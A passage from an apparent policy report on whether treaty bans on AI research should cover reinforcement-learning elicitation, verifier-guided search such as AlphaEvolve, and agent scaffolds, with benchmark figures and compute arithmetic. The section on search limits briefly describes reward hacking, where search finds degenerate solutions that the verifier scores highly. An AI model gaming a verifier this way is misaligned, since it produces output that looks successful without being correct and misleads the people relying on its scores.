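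Shao and colleagues point to one such habit, writing Python code as part of the reasoning without running it. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. At those rates, an increase to 90% would have raised the overall score by only about 8 points, and using code in every answer would have raised it by less than 12. Using code more often therefore accounts for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the code itself got better.

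Memorized test problems may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation because the datasets in question do not appear among Qwen's listed training sources, but that argument depends on the list being complete. The base model's starting score may also understate its ability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the official chat template substantially reduced the base model's accuracy, so some of the apparent learning may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

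The review treats the question as open. A regulator can't tell from the score alone whether a 20-point gain on a familiar test reflects better reasoning, more consistent use of existing abilities, memorized problems or correctly formatted answers.

### How often a model has to succeed before it learns

An experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the studies disagree. The researchers trained tiny language models on 9 million games they had written themselves, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and the player needs a hammer. After two failures with the key, it is better to switch to the hammer.

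The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, most reinforcement learning runs learned to use it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch rarer. With four to eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch. At the original budget, the usual test would have indicated that reinforcement learning was only reinforcing existing behavior.

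Runs were more likely to learn the switch when the expected number of groups with at least one winning attempt that used the new action was higher. When that number was about 10, one run in ten learned the switch. At 35, half did, and at 80, nine in ten did. Most runs learned the switch for all nine of the tested rules or for none of them. One run learned it for a rule on which it had never tried the alternative tool.

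Applying the same count to larger models could reconcile some of the conflicting results. If a strategy succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, about 53 of the 332,800 groups of 16 attempts in R1-Zero's training would contain a success. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, which had about 57,600 groups of 8, fewer than 5 would. If the threshold were similar, R1-Zero would probably learn the strategy and the model in the shorter run would not. A test with 1,024 attempts at a problem would find the strategy only about 1% of the time, so most researchers would conclude that the base model didn't have it.

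The calculation is only an illustration. The largest model in the experiment had 85 million weights, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the figure of 35 is specific to their puzzle and training method. They could not yet repeat the test on a 7-billion-weight model because it didn't play the games reliably. Still, the idea fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same obstacle for the problems that most need new reasoning, and proposes training on a sequence of problems to overcome it.

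The evidence now suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on one subject mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Longer runs, or runs with well-chosen problems, can probably add new abilities, especially by combining existing skills. Nobody has shown where training shifts from one effect to the other in a large commercial model.

### Elicitation as a legal line

Neither of the 2025 draft treaties exempts elicitation. A drafter who wanted to exempt it would have to define when a model "already has" an ability. The obvious way is to choose a number of attempts, k. If the base model solves a problem within k attempts, training that makes it solve the problem reliably would count as elicitation.

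Many cases would depend on the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In the experiment with 821 competition problems, training appears to extend the model's ability greatly when k is 1 but not when k is 256. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. A rule based on whether a model could ever produce an answer would therefore classify everything as elicitation. Pass@k also requires a reliable way to check answers, which is often missing for tasks such as planning a long research project.

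Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit applies only to the prompt and settings in the test. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes did much better with a prompt unrelated to the problem. Testing can show that a model has at least some level of ability, but nobody can yet establish an upper bound. An inspector therefore couldn't prove that a developer had added an ability instead of drawing out one the model already had.

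The distinction between adding abilities and drawing them out also corresponds poorly to what a treaty's drafters would want to prevent. Distillation extended the smaller model's abilities in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, but it mostly spreads abilities that a stronger model already has. By the same test, reinforcement learning on the world's strongest model might only draw out existing abilities and still produce the most useful system yet built.

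### The case for exempting elicitation

If an ability is already in the weights, banning research on how to use it doesn't remove it. Anyone with the weights may find it later, as players did with chain-of-thought prompting. It would be safer for governments to learn early what existing models can do and set their limits on training accordingly. If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model is a ceiling, a cap on pre-training would also limit what elicitation could achieve, and exempting elicitation research would add little risk.

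A ban on elicitation could also leave safety evaluators with weaker methods than someone who ignored the ban would have. Reinforcement learning may also become a measuring tool. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards to find out how well a model can perform without being told which answers are right.

Much post-training also benefits ordinary users by teaching models to follow instructions, write readable answers and make fewer mistakes on tasks they can already do. An exemption would spare companies from justifying each of these improvements.

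### The case against

The main objection is that reliability is often what makes an ability useful or dangerous. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step half the time finishes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model finishes about 60% of the time. This counts as elicitation under a pass@k test with a large enough k, since the untrained model sometimes succeeded, but only the trained model could do the job unsupervised.

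Someone who can easily check results might use a model without reinforcement learning by running it thousands of times and keeping the correct answers. This is often practical in mathematics and programming, but much less so when each failure costs money, takes a week in a laboratory or alerts the target of an attack. In those cases, a rule that exempts gains in reliability would exempt most of the gains that matter.

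Developers would also have trouble applying the exemption honestly, because the same run may first improve the format of answers and later teach the model to combine skills. In the puzzle experiments, runs with the same settings sometimes had opposite results, so even a careful researcher could not always have predicted which kind to declare. A less careful researcher could sample the base model until it produced one correct answer and present that as proof that it already had the ability.

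Evaluators don't need a general exemption, because the November agreement already lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations. The body could attach conditions, such as keeping the trained weights in a secure facility or deleting them after the test. Those conditions would concern who does the work and what happens to the result, which officials can check more easily than whether an ability is new. This seems better than a general exemption, provided independent evaluators can get permission quickly.

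Short reinforcement learning runs mostly draw out existing abilities, but a limit in FLOP is a poor way to limit the number of attempts in a run. The November agreement's reporting threshold is 10²² FLOP. With answers of 1,000 tokens and the same compute per weight as in the R1-Zero estimate, a model with 1.5 billion weights could make about 670 million attempts within that threshold, more than 100 times as many as R1-Zero made. A small model starts with fewer useful behaviors and may waste most of those attempts, but its developer could search for rare successes on a very large scale without having to report the run.

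## Search guided by a verifier, from board games to AlphaEvolve

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier to decide how to change a model's weights. In search, software uses the verifier to pick the model's best attempts at each new problem, without changing the weights. The treaty drafts of 2025 do not count such search as training. Search is much older than language models, and people use the same algorithms for board games and chemistry, so a ban that names an algorithm would affect people who do not work with language models.

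### Choosing the best of N answers

In the simplest search, the model answers the same question N times, a verifier scores each answer, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is 88%, by the formula behind pass@k. With a verifier that never makes a mistake, the whole system also succeeds 88% of the time.

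When a verifier's scores are uncertain, it helps to consider how often each answer appears as well as how it scores. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, added up the scores of identical answers. If a model answers 12 once with a score of 0.9, and 15 twice with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the plain rule returns 12 because it has the highest single score, while the weighted rule returns 15 because its scores add up to 1.1.

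Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in public software, an open-weight model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. However, the researchers used the benchmark's own tests as the verifier. A programmer with a new bug often has no test that recognizes a correct repair, so 56% is closer to an upper limit than to the success rate a programmer could expect.

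### Monte Carlo tree search

Choosing the best of N wastes effort, because the model finishes every answer, including those that start badly. When a solution consists of a series of choices, such as moves in a game, software can instead build a tree of possible continuations and spend most of its time on the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the software follows the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n). Here n is how often it has tried the move, w is how many of those tries ended in a win, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant.
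2. Expansion. On reaching a position that is not in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Updating. It records the result for every move on the path.

The first part of the formula is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves that the software has tried only a few times. The table shows the values for three moves after 20 simulated games, with c set to 1.4.

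| Move | Wins / tries | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| B | 3 / 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| C | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.46 |

The software tries B next, although A has won more often. If the software loses that game, B's total falls to 1.35, and it tries C, the move with the worst record. As the number of tries grows, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends mainly on win rates. When time runs out, the software usually plays the move it has tried most.

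The method comes from computer Go. In 2006 Rémi Coulom used it in his program Crazy Stone and named it, and that year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the selection formula. Earlier methods had worked poorly for Go because nobody could write a good rule for judging an unfinished position. Tree search could instead judge a position roughly by playing random games from it. Today the open-source programs KataGo, for Go, and Leela Chess Zero, for chess, use tree search. AiZynthFinder, a tool from the drug company AstraZeneca, uses it to plan how to make a molecule, working backwards from the molecule to ingredients a laboratory can buy.

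In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero replaced the random games with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The network then learned to predict the results of its own searches, which improved the next round of searches. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the results after 40 days and 4.9 million games. With search, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so search added more than 2,000 points with no change to the weights.

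With a language model, reasoning steps take the place of moves. Snell and colleagues trained a verifier to score each step and used it to guide beam search, a simplified tree search. The model writes N possible first steps, the software keeps the best quarter, and the model writes four continuations of each. The selection and continuation repeat until the solutions are complete.

### How search compute substitutes for training compute

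*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was among the first papers to measure how far training compute and search compute can substitute for each other. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. He then varied the size of the search tree each network used in play. On a 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search compute. Ten times as much search compute improved play about as much as seven times as much training compute. The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to take much less compute, since it has to find a good move in only one position while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Each network's strength leveled off when its search tree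 grew large, which limited how far search could replace training.

Language models have no fixed exchange rate of this kind. Snell and colleagues compared a version of PaLM 2, a Google model, with one about 14 times larger on competition mathematics. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for pre-training and use together. Pre-training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text, so if the larger model has M times as many weights, the smaller one can spend

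M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal compute on each answer, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in pre-training. With M at 14, the smaller model can spend about 258 times its normal compute when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22. A model that answers few questions has a large budget for each of them, because its developer saved so much on training.

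On easy and medium problems, the smaller model with search usually did better when R was low. On hard problems, or when R was high, the larger model usually did better. No search method achieved much on the hardest fifth of the problems. The team also found that choosing the search method according to a problem's difficulty gave the same accuracy with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per problem.

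*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion weights, using a well-chosen search strategy, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The best strategy again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. All these language model results concern mathematics or programming, where answers are relatively easy to check.

### Where the gains level off

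Search can fail because the model never writes a correct answer or because the verifier doesn't identify one. Brown and colleagues found the first problem in the Pythia models, which had seen little code in training and solved no programming contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a much stronger small model, went from solving 0.02% of the problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

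The second problem is more common, and extra compute doesn't solve it. Suppose the model that is right 10% of the time is paired with a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct 69% of the time. If the software returns the first accepted answer, the system succeeds 66% of the time with 20 attempts, and more attempts can't raise that above 69%. With a perfect verifier, the system would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

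Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Meta's Llama-3-8B wrote at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking an answer by majority voting and with a neural network that scores answers, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. These selection methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Voting can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

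A more thorough search can make results worse, because it also finds more of the verifier's mistakes. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, beam search beat best-of-N on small budgets but often fell behind on large ones. It sometimes produced solutions that ended in empty repetition or were only a step or two long, because the verifier scored them highly. This is the inference-time counterpart of the reward hacking that DeepSeek tried to avoid in training.

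Automatic tests have faults too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same repair. In a set of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. The most reliable verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. They work only on statements that someone has translated into a formal language.

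### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies search to computer programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores. In each round, the system takes a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes to the code. The system then applies the changes, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores the result.

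The database keeps different kinds of programs, including some that are not the current best, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Google's fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, proposed many of the changes, and Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed fewer but better ones. To save time, the evaluator can run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals and worked on a single short function. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can rewrite hundreds of lines. Each evaluation can take as much as 100 hours of computing, so the language models may account for only a small part of the total computing.

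AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in neural networks. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The saving grows with matrix size because the method also works on blocks of numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. But the new method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so it doesn't speed up the real-number arithmetic in AI models. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, though those can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

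AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. The team also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, such as packing shapes as tightly as possible. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of these results were previously unknown, so it would be odd to describe them as abilities the language model already had. By the usual definitions, AlphaEvolve extended the model's abilities without any training.

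Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. According to Novikov and colleagues, it found a better way to schedule work in data centers, simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips, and sped up the training of the language model it runs on. This last use matters more for a research ban than the mathematics does, because it saves training compute.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and the scores that guided the search, because they often discovered what they wanted only after seeing early results. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* notes that a discovery in mathematics also needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can certify it.

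Other developers soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source ones, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), works with open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Those published results came from DeepMind's own runs, so the comparison doesn't hold the budget equal, but it suggests that the method no longer depends on Google's models or software. In 2026, researchers adapted the approach to more specialized work. *CVEvolve* (2026) uses it to find algorithms for processing scientific data, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's AI chips. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites another successor, EvoX, described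 as "meta-evolution".

### What search does to a cap on training compute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in early 2025 that caps on training compute could fail if people can buy more capability after training. From Jones's work and a later study by Epoch AI, he took the estimate that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He turned this into a rule of thumb:

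effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the top limit in the November agreement, runs with 10,000 times its usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷.

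The rule is rough. Ord points out that many search methods reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. He also expected developers to keep raising these plateaus, and cited OpenAI's o3, which had used 10,000 times as much inference compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest that inference compute substitutes well for training compute on problems a model can already sometimes solve, but hardly at all on those it can't.

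Hardware limits would restrict how many questions people can treat this way more than how much compute they can spend on any one of them. Suppose a model with 32 billion weights, the size of Olmo 3, normally gives answers 1,000 tokens long. By the rule of thumb, spending 10,000 times the usual compute on one answer takes 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the November agreement would leave uninspected, could do this in about seven minutes, even at a tenth of the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training. A million such answers would take the same cluster about 13 years. Someone with a single important problem, such as finding a flaw in one piece of software, could get nearly the full benefit, while a company with many customers would need large data centers.

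Some of Ord's conclusions favor control. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per answer, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a dangerous new model would spread more slowly. Stolen or published weights would also be less useful, because whoever had them would still have to pay for inference. But inference is easier than training to split across many locations, so governments would learn less from monitoring the largest data centers.

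Ord also says a developer could use search to improve a model's answers, train the model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. He thinks this might make general models improve very quickly, but he stresses that it might also stall. The training steps would count toward the limits in the November agreement, but searches that the developer ran and stored beforehand might not.

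Later papers on the same problem mostly keep training thresholds but give them a smaller role. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties tied to inference. It concludes that thresholds help identify models that deserve a closer look but can't govern what happens after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any compute measure used as a proxy for performance.

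*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper that builds on the November agreement, lists inference scaling among the developments that could erode a training cap. Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett would permit inference on existing models, which he assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. He expects that monitoring inference would be much harder than restricting training. He adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, people may be able to get them only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. The 16-chip example suggests that this holds for widespread use but not always for a single task.

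### What a ban could name

A ban on the search algorithm would be the easiest restriction to write but the least useful. Monte Carlo tree search has been public for twenty years, and the ban would also apply to chess programs and chemistry tools. It would miss simpler methods, such as generating N answers and choosing the best, which takes only a few lines of code.

Drafters could instead ban search with a general-purpose model. This would spare the chess players and chemists but would cover a programmer who asks a model for ten versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests. To exempt the programmer, drafters could restrict only research on new ways to search, as the notes to the November agreement seem to do. It would then remain legal to use the open-source versions of AlphaEvolve, even on new problems, but developing the next version might be illegal.

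The verifier is a more promising target for restrictions because it determines what the search improves. AlphaEvolve can use the same software and weights to pack hexagons or speed up language model training, with only the starting program and the evaluator changed. A ban could cover evaluators that score the capability of a general-purpose model, the cost of training one, or the efficiency of AI chips. Such a ban would have stopped Google from using AlphaEvolve on its own model training but still allowed the mathematical work. Both treaty drafts already restrict some of these improvements, no matter how people find them.

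Some cases would still be hard to decide. A faster way to multiply matrices is a result in mathematics, but it could also make training cheaper. The encryption project rewards programs that run faster on AI chips, and some of its tricks might work for neural networks too. Enforcement would be about as hard as it is for prompts. A company that offers AlphaEvolve as a service could read its customers' evaluators, but not evaluators run on private machines.

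The remaining option is a limit on inference compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives four reasons why this would not be enough for advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than with training. Several parties can share the work. It is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins, especially if one agent stores intermediate results that another uses later. And agents that learn as they work make inference hard to separate from training. The amounts of compute involved are also ordinary. Brown and colleagues made 75,000 attempts at 300 bugs, which a company selling access to a model could easily mistake for the work of many customers.

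Ord sees a more basic difficulty in that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while one that included inference would have to regulate how people use them. He tentatively suggests a threshold that would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would cover reasoning models and still apply to the model instead of its user. But it would miss much of the search described in this section. Brown and colleagues got large gains from base models with no such training, and Snell and colleagues put part of the extra training into a separate verifier, which a developer could later add to someone else's model.

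## Agent scaffolds: the ARC-AGI results and coding agents

Scaffolds, which give a model tools and a memory, can also improve its results without changing its weights. In September 2026, changing the scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%. Yet in several studies of coding agents that year, elaborate commercial scaffolds barely outperformed one with about a hundred lines of code. Anyone drafting restrictions on AI research has to decide whether work on scaffolds counts as AI research.

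### One coding task, step by step

mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source scaffold for repairing software. Suppose a user asks it to fix a program that crashes when it averages an empty list.

The scaffold first sends the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the user's description of the bug. The model can only produce text, so it replies with some reasoning and a command, perhaps one that searches every file for the word "average". This request is called a tool call. mini-SWE-agent offers only one tool, the bash command line, but a programmer can use it to read, edit and run almost anything. The scaffold runs the command and captures the output, which might be a file name and a line number.

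It then adds the command and its output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the conversation is its only record of what it has done. In the next steps, the model might display the file, change the line that divides by the length of the list, and run the program's tests. If a test fails, the next input includes the error message, and the model can try another repair. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a limit. According to the project's description on PyPI, a public index of Python software, every command runs independently of the ones before it, which makes it easy to confine the agent to an isolated test environment.

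The conversation grows with each step. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, the 40th call contains 60,500 tokens, and the 40 calls together contain 1.25 million. Every model has a context window, the most text it can process at once. mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history and stops if the history no longer fits. Other scaffolds drop the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode compact automatically and add special tools for searching and editing files. These choices change what the model has to work with when it picks its next action.

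### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024, makes puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its third series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games. A model scores higher if it needs fewer actions.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives results for two scaffolds, which the foundation calls harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The games were "semi-private", meaning ARC Prize doesn't publish them but has to send them to the model's provider during the test.

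| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

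The two best scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. ARC Prize reports single runs, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between actions and to compact long conversations. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined the unexpectedly low 7.8% score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the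 reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter depends on features each company designs for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol.

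The foundation had also kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for a particular task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in one test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about the games and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard score, which is the better guide to how Astra compares with a rival model, and the Provider Adapter score, which is the better guide to what a customer can do with it.

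Under a ban that exempted elicitation, most of this gain would probably qualify for the exemption, because OpenAI trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and the Standard harness removes that reasoning.

Outsiders may be able to get similar gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 with Strands' open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is Strands' own result, and outsiders can normally test only on the public games, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

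### A solo researcher's system for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the previous series, consists of colored-grid puzzles, with no actions or games. Each task shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and submit at most two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built as an independent researcher over several months in late 2025, using AI tools to write the code and explore designs.

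For each task, the system collects up to 29 answers from three commercial models: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce eight answers from a text version of the grids, ten from pictures of them, and eleven by writing programs that transform the grids. If the early answers largely agree, the system skips the more expensive attempts.

Land found that on the hardest tasks most attempts shared the same mistake, so majority voting would choose a wrong answer. Instead, three separate runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each gets all the answers with their reasoning and picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. If the judges choose A then B, B then A, and A then C, the totals are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the system submits A and B. On the public tasks, the judges got 7 more of the 167 test grids right than majority voting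 did, and they accounted for 13% of the total cost. They may also combine parts of several answers into a new one. But they can't help when no model produces the needed idea, and all 29 attempts failed on one task that Land illustrates.

When ARC Prize announced the result on February 3, 2026, the system led the verified leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with 72.9%. It cost $38.99 per task, or about $4,700 for all 120. GPT-5.2 on its own had scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, so the system added 20 points for about 20 times the price. Land's own run on the public tasks scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task. He attributes the higher cost of the verified run mainly to paying for calls to OpenAI's service that failed.

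Land submitted the system on December 15, 2025, and he writes that models released since then had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. He expects the same method to do better with stronger models, but to beat the best of them by a smaller margin.

Under a halt on training, no stronger model would close the gap, so a scaffold like Land's could stay ahead for years, and other people would have more reason to improve it. They would not need a laboratory, since Land never had access to the models' weights and a full run cost less than a single H100. Another outside team, Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

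### Coding agents gain little from elaborate scaffolds

If scaffolds added this much to every kind of work, the best coding agents would be well ahead of mini-SWE-agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested this with seven models in three scaffolds. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Liu and Han also repeated many runs unchanged, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the larger of their two SWE-bench sets, with both results where they ran the same model and scaffold twice.

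| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold altered about as many. Liu and Han found some real differences that depended on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one Qwen model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems.

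Earlier in the year, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made a similar comparison on longer tasks. It compared the two products with METR's own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, so the two performed about equally. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of resamplings, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR notes that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests leave the agent alone.

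Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds barely changed the accuracy of two open-weight models on 642 tasks, but a third model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on series of requests to change the same software. None of three fuller scaffolds clearly beat mini-SWE-agent with any model, and they were clearly worse in five of the twelve comparisons.

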